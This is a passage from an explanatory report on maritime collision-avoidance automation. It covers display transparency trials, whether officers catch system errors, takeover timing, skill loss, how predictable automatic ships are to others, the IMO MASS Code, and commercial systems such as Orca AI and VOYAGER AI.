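The 17 experiments in the 2022 review covered fields such as military drones, self-driving cars, aviation and nuclear power, but none was about navigating a ship. Twelve used people who were not experts in the task, mostly students or members of the public, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

Nine of the experiments measured situation awareness; some found an improvement and others found no effect. Only two found a higher workload, which matches the result with the 34 navigators. When people had to judge a system's proposals, transparency slowed their responses in one experiment, sped them up in two, and made no difference in another. The delay in van de Merwe's experiment therefore probably came from that display and task, and other designs might avoid it.

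The review also contains the best evidence that transparency can help people catch errors. In three of the experiments where the system made proposals, people with more transparent systems accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones. A fourth found no effect. Van de Merwe and colleagues found no experiment in which transparency made these decisions less accurate, though in one, pilots did less to verify the plans they were given.

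A later paper, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, also says that transparency typically helps people judge more accurately when to accept or reject advice. But it cites research in which people became less accurate because they were biased towards agreeing with the system. An explanation can have this effect if it gives people a reason to agree without helping them find mistakes.

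Where the information appears may also matter. Skraaning and Jamieson ran three simulator experiments with licensed nuclear power plant crews, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. In the first two, the displays showed what the automation of individual components was doing, and the crews responded faster to upsets and reported less workload. In the third, a program ran procedures for the whole plant and reported its activities on separate screens. The crews' awareness did not improve, and they detected fewer deviations and made fewer checks. The review suggests that the crews struggled to monitor the plant and the program at once, and that the extra screens distracted them.

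The third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the screens, so we can't tell which change caused the trouble. It still gives designers a reason to put a collision-avoidance system's reasoning on the radar or chart the watchkeeper already uses, as van de Merwe and Madsen both did. A separate screen of explanations would compete with the traffic for attention.

### Who caught the errors

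For ships, the clearest figures on catching errors come from 56 simulator runs in Norway, in which seven deck officers each faced eight encounters in a fjord crossed by ferries. These are probably the same runs as in the dotted-line trial, because the set-ups match so closely. Experts had judged beforehand that the officers should intervene in four encounters and leave the system alone in the other four.

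The officers did well in simple traffic and less well in complex traffic. All seven rightly intervened in one encounter. In another, a ferry unexpectedly gave way although it was the stand-on vessel, and five officers took over when the experts saw no need. Overall, the officers missed necessary interventions exactly as often as they made unnecessary ones. The results for individual officers and encounters imply at least seven mistakes of each kind, so the officers let through at least a quarter of the 28 manoeuvres they should have stopped.

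Officers varied widely in how often they intervened. One took over in seven of the eight encounters, which caught every error but also overruled three of the four good manoeuvres. Another intervened only twice, and so missed at least half of the errors. The first officer chose correctly five times out of eight, slightly better than the system, which was right half the time. If the system were right 87.5% of the time, an officer who overruled good and bad manoeuvres at the same rates as the first would choose correctly only 34% of the time.

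Officers who said they understood the system's reasoning did not clearly intervene less often or make more accurate decisions. If these were the same seven people, those who felt they understood the system also rated it as more accurate, but were not noticeably better at telling its good manoeuvres from its bad ones.

Every officer saw the same kind of display, so the 56 runs measured how well officers caught errors but not whether more transparency would have helped. The Colorado State experiment with confidence ratings tested this and found no detectable difference, but its students saw a percentage instead of reasons. The table shows what the main trials found on each of the four outcomes.

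| Trial | Liking the display | Understanding the system | Accepting its advice | Catching its errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van de Merwe and colleagues, 34 navigators | No result reported | Better with more transparency | No result reported | No result reported |
| Madsen and colleagues, dotted line | High ratings | Moderate, by the students' own ratings | Mixed, judging by the 56 runs | Uneven in the 56 runs, with no second display to compare |
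| Madsen and colleagues, layers | Preference for projections | Not uniformly better | Some passivity | Better performance, according to Madsen's slides |
| Experiments with proposals in the 2022 review | Outside its scope | Too few measurements to judge | More correct proposals accepted in three | More wrong proposals rejected in three |

Navigators' ability to catch errors is difficult to study because good systems make few of them. Suppose a new display raised the share of errors that navigators catch from 60% to 80%. A trial would need about 80 wrong recommendations per display to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If the system were right 95% of the time, navigators would have to judge about 1,600 recommendations per display to encounter that many errors, compared with about 160 if it were right half the time. A real trial would need more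 in either case because decisions by the same person tend to resemble one another.

Researchers therefore have good reason to make half of the suggestions bad. But navigators who keep getting bad advice will probably check the next suggestion more carefully than a watchkeeper whose system has been right for a month.

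## Automatic systems with a person in reserve

If an automatic system avoids every collision for a month, its supervisor gets no practice in that time. They may never have compared the system's reasoning with their own, because nothing required it. If something then goes wrong, they have to find out what the system was doing, decide whether it was right and perhaps steer the ship themselves. Officers on nearby ships have even less information, since they mostly have to judge an automatic ship by how it moves.

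This arrangement may become common. Kei (2026) writes in *MASS Momentum* that the industry's focus is shifting from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. Kei is a vice president at ABS, a classification society that sets technical standards for ships.

### From the alert to the helm

A takeover can begin either when the system detects that it can't cope and hands over, or when the supervisor notices the system making a mistake. According to Zhang and colleagues, supervisors can err by taking over needlessly, taking over at the wrong time, or failing to take over.

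The first step is usually an alert. Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, an alert should sound when a critical system exceeds, or is about to exceed, the conditions it can handle. An audible alert should direct the supervisor to the right display, which shows the cause on request. But the system can only raise an alert about a problem it detects, so a program that misclassifies a turning ship as one on a steady course may not raise one.

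Regular inspections are a poor substitute, especially in remote centres, where Man and Persson expect operators may have to supervise several ships at once. Zhang and colleagues describe a "six-ships concept", in which one operator supervises up to six ships in quiet open sea and spends about ten minutes on each every hour. Each ship goes unwatched for 50 minutes at a time. If an error begins at a random moment and triggers no alert, the operator will next look at that ship an average of about 21 minutes later. Two ships meeting head-on at 15 knots cover the last six miles in 12 minutes, and 63% of such encounters would begin and end between inspections.

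The supervisor then has to reconstruct the situation. Like any watchkeeper, they need to know where the traffic is and which rules apply, but they also need to know what the system has already done. If the ship has slowed down, for example, they have to work out whether it slowed for the crossing ship or for the fishing boat beyond it.

An operator ashore may have to do this through cameras, with delayed or blurred pictures and no feel for the ship's motion. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulator trial in which an operator first had only ARPA data, and then also a camera with a limited field of view. With the camera, the operator slowed down before turning sharply, which was safer. But the operator said that a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier and better assessment. So the same person may choose a different manoeuvre from shore than from the bridge.

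In the procedure that Zhang and colleagues set out, the system first gets a fixed period to find a solution. The supervisor then accepts or overrides that solution, or has to devise a manoeuvre if there isn't one. Supervisors therefore get the least help in the encounters the system couldn't solve, and the ships have been getting closer while it tried. Overriding a proposed plan is also risky, since the Colorado State students replaced far more correct turns than wrong ones when they rejected advice.

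Taking control should be the quickest step. The MASS Code calls for an override that is simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. Only one place may have control at a time, and displays both ashore and on board must show which. But if the supervisor takes over halfway through a turn and simply puts the rudder amidships, the ship settles on a course that neither they nor the program chose.

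### How long a takeover takes

Researchers have timed takeovers much more often in cars than on ships. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2025 review, found that drivers' mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. A ship's supervisor could probably reach for a control about as fast, but would likely need much longer to understand the traffic around the ship.

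*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, by Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, cites studies that suggest around 20 seconds or more for ships. Those studies assume the person is already in the control room. On a ship that keeps a small crew but doesn't require them to watch the system, an officer might first have to get to the bridge. Wróbel and colleagues base their own work on expert knowledge, so it doesn't supply the missing timings. The dotted-line trial by Madsen and colleagues doesn't supply them either, because it gave students at least 60 seconds but didn't measure how long they needed.

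Two ships closing at 17 knots cover less than a tenth of a mile in 20 seconds. If an officer needs five minutes to reach the bridge and another five to understand the encounter, the ships cover 2.8 miles. On an unattended bridge, the time needed to fetch and brief an officer therefore matters much more than the speed of the override.

A system can try to give the supervisor time to catch up by manoeuvring cautiously. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) presents a design in which a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, proposes one cautious manoeuvre with a brief reason, or proposes nothing. The operator can override it at any moment. The researchers designed it for supervising several ships but tested it on only one. The MASS Code similarly requires a ship to have at least one predefined "fallback state" for when it can no longer operate within its limits.

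But no single manoeuvre is cautious in every encounter. In the earlier crossing, the give-way vessel turned 30 degrees to starboard to pass 1.21 miles behind the stand-on vessel. Suppose the stand-on vessel is automatic, and its fallback is to slow from 12 knots to 6. If it slows just as the other ship turns, the CPA falls to less than 0.1 miles. The give-way vessel's watchkeeper would still have about 23 minutes to respond, but a change of speed is probably harder to notice than a turn.

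### Loss of practice

MarineLink's *Time to Rethink Watchkeeping* (2026) reports the UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's view that people are poor at monitoring systems and find other things to do when they are under-stimulated. This may help explain the passivity that Madsen and colleagues saw in their display trial.

Even an attentive supervisor gets less practice at choosing manoeuvres. Suppose an officer used to deal with 400 encounters a year, and an automatic system now handles 99% of them. The four left for the officer are likely to be among the hardest, because the program couldn't handle them, and the officer no longer gets the easy encounters that used to keep their skills up.

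Students in Manzey and colleagues' laboratory study had trouble when they went back to working by hand, which is some evidence for this effect. But the study can't show how quickly an experienced officer's skills would fade.

In *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, an opinion article from November 2026, Tsipursky worries that officers may learn to recognise a system's conclusions but forget how to reconstruct them from the evidence. In his proposed drill, an AI assistant gives a reassuring summary and the instructor then supplies a conflicting observation. The trainee has to identify what the summary claims, what would confirm or contradict it, what remains unknown and when to involve the officer or master in charge.

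Tsipursky offers no data on whether the drill works. It lets officers practise the judgement that a takeover requires, though without the time pressure. They would also need to keep manoeuvring ships by hand, at sea or in a simulator.

The case against leaving a person in reserve is weaker on the open ocean. Kalevi Tervo of ABB, which develops autonomous ship controls, told MarineLink that the "sweet spot" for an electronic lookout is good weather on open seas, where long inactivity tires or bores the crew. The bridge could then be unattended under certain conditions. Officers would lose little practice, much less than in busy waters, because they would meet few ships. A rested officer might also judge an encounter better than one who has watched an empty sea for hours.

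The MASS Code calls for watchkeeping duties that keep people attentive, and for joint drills for crews and remote operators. It also lets governments accept remote operating experience in place of sea service when they renew certificates. So an operator could stay qualified after years of mostly supervising, unless the government also checks that they can still handle a ship.

### How the ship looks from another bridge

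The watchkeeper of a nearby ship can't see an automatic ship's planned track or the reasons for it. Zhang and colleagues note that opaque systems are hard for both nearby seafarers and remote operators to predict. Rule 8 addresses the same difficulty between human officers by requiring manoeuvres to be readily apparent. A program that recalculates every few seconds, or issues one rudder command at a time, could easily produce the series of small alterations that the rule discourages.

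Suppose the give-way vessel in the worked encounter is automatic, and reaches its new course in six turns of five degrees, one every two minutes. If each turn is instantaneous, a perfect radar on the stand-on vessel would show:

| Minutes since first turn | Automatic ship's new course | Predicted CPA (miles) | Automatic ship would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before turning | 000° | 0.35 | Ahead |
| 0 | 005° | 0.09 | Ahead |
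| 2 | 010° | 0.15 | Astern |
| 4 | 015° | 0.36 | Astern |
| 6 | 020° | 0.54 | Astern |
| 8 | 025° | 0.69 | Astern |
| 10 | 030° | 0.81 | Astern |

The automatic ship is giving way from the start, but its first turn makes the predicted CPA worse. After four minutes the CPA is back to about its initial value. A watchkeeper who looked only at the CPA could reasonably conclude that the other ship wasn't giving way, and that Rule 17 now allowed the stand-on vessel to manoeuvre.

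A real radar can lag by up to three minutes, which would make the sequence even harder to read. The reading might not settle until minute 13, about five minutes before the closest approach. A single 30-degree turn at the start would give a CPA of 1.21 miles, and the radar should show it by minute three.

Timing can mislead the other watchkeeper too. In the MAXCMAS trials, people tended to turn earlier than the automatic system. A ship that waits longer than most officers would may look as if it isn't going to act, even if it later makes a large and correct turn. The stand-on vessel might then turn just before the automatic ship does.

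Designers can address both problems. Predicting other ships' turns helped Johansen and colleagues' optimiser make one clear turn. Designers could also penalise any manoeuvre that would not show clearly on the other ship's radar within three minutes. None of the seven cost terms described earlier measures this directly.

Robosys, which makes an automatic navigation system called VOYAGER AI, compared the courses the system chose with those people chose on simulators at the Australian Maritime College. Participants had to guess which courses people had set. Nigel Lee, the company's chief strategy officer, says the system's choices were "in the middle of the pack" and the people's were more extreme. An automatic ship that behaves like a typical officer should be easier to predict. But the account of the test comes from the vendor, and MarineLink gives no figures for how often the participants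 guessed correctly. Recognising a style of navigation is also easier than predicting a turn before the ship makes it.

Watchkeepers who are unsure about another ship sometimes call it by radio, as the Dover recordings showed. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites a simulator study by Hodne and others in which participants trusted a conversational program speaking over marine VHF radio less than they trusted a human officer. Hodne and colleagues wanted such a program linked more closely to the ship's autonomous system, with people in the remote centre still overseeing it. Without those links, the program might announce a turn that the ship doesn't make.

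Zhang and colleagues also discuss screens and coloured light strips on the hull, which could signal states such as "warning". These might help in a harbour, but probably not at four or five miles, when watchkeepers should be deciding what to do. The researchers also suggest a standard way for ships to share their routes and intentions over the VHF data exchange system (VDES). MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* explains that VDES carries more data than AIS and authenticates messages. IMO expects the rules allowing VDES as an alternative to AIS to take effect in January 2028.

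A broadcast plan helps only if the ship keeps to it. If an optimiser broadcasts a turn to starboard and switches to a slightly better manoeuvre half a minute later, the watchkeeper on the other ship may already have acted on the first message. The program would need to keep to a broadcast plan unless there was a good reason to change it.

### What the MASS Code requires

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code in May 2026, with effect from 1 July. It applies to cargo ships with autonomous or remote functions when the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for them. The code gives these ships no privilege over conventional ones, so a watchkeeper who meets such a ship follows the ordinary COLREGs and can expect it to do the same.

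An advisory system probably doesn't make a ship a MASS. The code calls a process autonomous if it was designed and verified to determine "control actions" without human intervention under specified conditions. Read literally, however, the definition could cover an ARPA, because those actions include acquiring and analysing information as well as deciding and acting, the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues use.

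The code's preamble guards against that reading by stating that enhanced automation alone does not make a ship a MASS. Its test is whether autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces functions that the crew would otherwise perform. Shipping Australia contrasts this with having decision-support technology on board, and says the practical questions include where control lies. The word "augments" still leaves some doubt about whether the test covers an advisory system that watchkeepers follow almost every time.

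People responsible for a MASS must be able to understand its output, verify its decisions as appropriate and override them. They should always be "able and prepared" to take over, with "ample time" and enough information to do so. As in Rule 8, "ample time" has no set length. An officer asleep in a cabin might count as prepared if the system can always give 20 minutes' warning, but surely not if it may give only two.

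The code also requires software to be transparent and explainable for all decision-making processes. It describes this mainly as ensuring that the relevant people understand the technology, how its developers built it and how it operates. Other provisions call for accurate, timely and unambiguous information during operations. None of these provisions clearly requires the system to give a reason for choosing one turn over another, so a company might try to comply with training, documents and a good display of the planned track.

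The requirements for collision avoidance are similarly general. An automatic ship must be able to act in good time and as the COLREGs require, based on a risk assessment and without creating another intolerable risk. The code doesn't separately require the ship's manoeuvres to be clear to other ships, but Rule 8 of the COLREGs already does.

Every MASS has one human master at a time, who remains responsible for its safe operation in every mode. The master may be ashore if nobody is on board, but should be on the ship if anyone is. Command may pass between several masters during a voyage, and each must have enough time to understand the situation before taking over. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, da Luz points out that the code does not determine international responsibility.

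The master is responsible for the ship's safe operation, and so can be responsible for a manoeuvre that a program chose and nobody had time to check. If the system hands over control 90 seconds before a collision, the designer or operating company may have failed to provide ample time, but that does not remove the master's responsibility. An investigator would need to know when the system could first have detected the problem, when it sounded the alert and what the supervisor could see.

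The code is voluntary for now. According to MarineLink, the committee is due to re-establish a working group at its December 2026 session to plan an "experience-building phase", in which governments try out the code. IMO plans to develop a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

### Systems that advise and systems that steer

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* says that a limited number of ships are crewless or remotely operated, and that more are undergoing trials. Companies have put advisory systems on many more ships. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* reports that the shipping company Seaspan expanded its use of Orca AI's watchkeeping assistant from small trials to 100 ships. Torsten Pedersen, who was involved in the rollout, says that managers also used the system's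 data to give captains feedback on their manoeuvres near ports, and that safety improved immediately.

Pedersen was a customer and has become an advocate, and the article gives no figures for those improvements. Even if they are real, some may have come from the feedback after each voyage rather than from what Orca AI displayed during encounters. Such feedback gives officers a reason to improve their own judgement instead of letting a system replace it.

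Texas A&M University's Smart-Sea also gives only advice. It identifies objects such as oil platforms in raw radar images, then recommends how and when to manoeuvre. The Maritime Executive's *Texas A&M Researchers Develop "Smart" Collision-Avoidance System* (2026) says preliminary data from a 70-metre research vessel support the prototype, but gives no numbers.

Smart-Sea takes the seafarer's experience into account when choosing the safest action. This could help, since a manoeuvre an expert can perform may be too difficult for a new officer. But two officers on the same bridge might then get different advice for the same encounter, and a junior officer learning from the recommendations might not realise why theirs differ.

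In June 2026 Avikus, a Korean company owned by HD Hyundai, began studying a "conditional unmanned bridge" with HD Hyundai's shipyard, ABS and the shipping company Polaris. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* explains that the system would run a 325,000-tonne ore carrier with nobody on the bridge while it crosses open ocean with little traffic. Polaris will use the ship's operating data, including how quickly the crew respond, to decide when the bridge needs an officer.

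The partners had only just launched the study, so it has no results yet. It could provide some of the missing takeover times if the partners measure how long officers take to understand an encounter as well as how long they take to arrive. Avikus's existing navigation support system is standard on new HD Hyundai ships, but that doesn't show that leaving the bridge empty is safe.

Anschütz and Robosys already offer systems that can steer around other ships. MarineLink reports that Anschütz tested its system in more than 250 collision scenarios in busy, narrow waters such as the Kiel Fjord. The company says every function performed excellently, including "confirmation", which may mean that an officer has to approve each manoeuvre. In 2025 Robosys fitted VOYAGER AI to a 26-metre boat that carries crews to offshore wind farms.

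| System | Who acts in an encounter | Stage reached | Evidence reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca AI | The watchkeeper | On 100 Seaspan ships | Statements from a customer and the company's chief executive |
| Smart-Sea | The watchkeeper | Prototype | Preliminary data, without figures |
| Avikus unmanned bridge | The system, with crew in reserve | Study launched | None yet |
| Anschütz | The system, possibly after approval | Tested in the Kiel Fjord | The company's summary of its own tests |
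| Robosys VOYAGER AI | The system | Fitted to a crew transfer vessel | The company's account of simulator trials |

None of these reports records how often officers overrode a system, or how often they were right to. A count of overrides alone would be hard to interpret, because few overrides could mean that the system is nearly always right or that nobody is checking it. To tell which, independent reviewers would have to judge a sample of the manoeuvres officers allowed as well as those they stopped.

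The MASS Code could make such a review possible. It calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct a ship's automated decisions, and investigators and flag states can request them. But companies have to keep the data for only 30 days. Unless governments collect the logs routinely during the experience-building phase, most records of uneventful encounters could be gone before anyone studies them.
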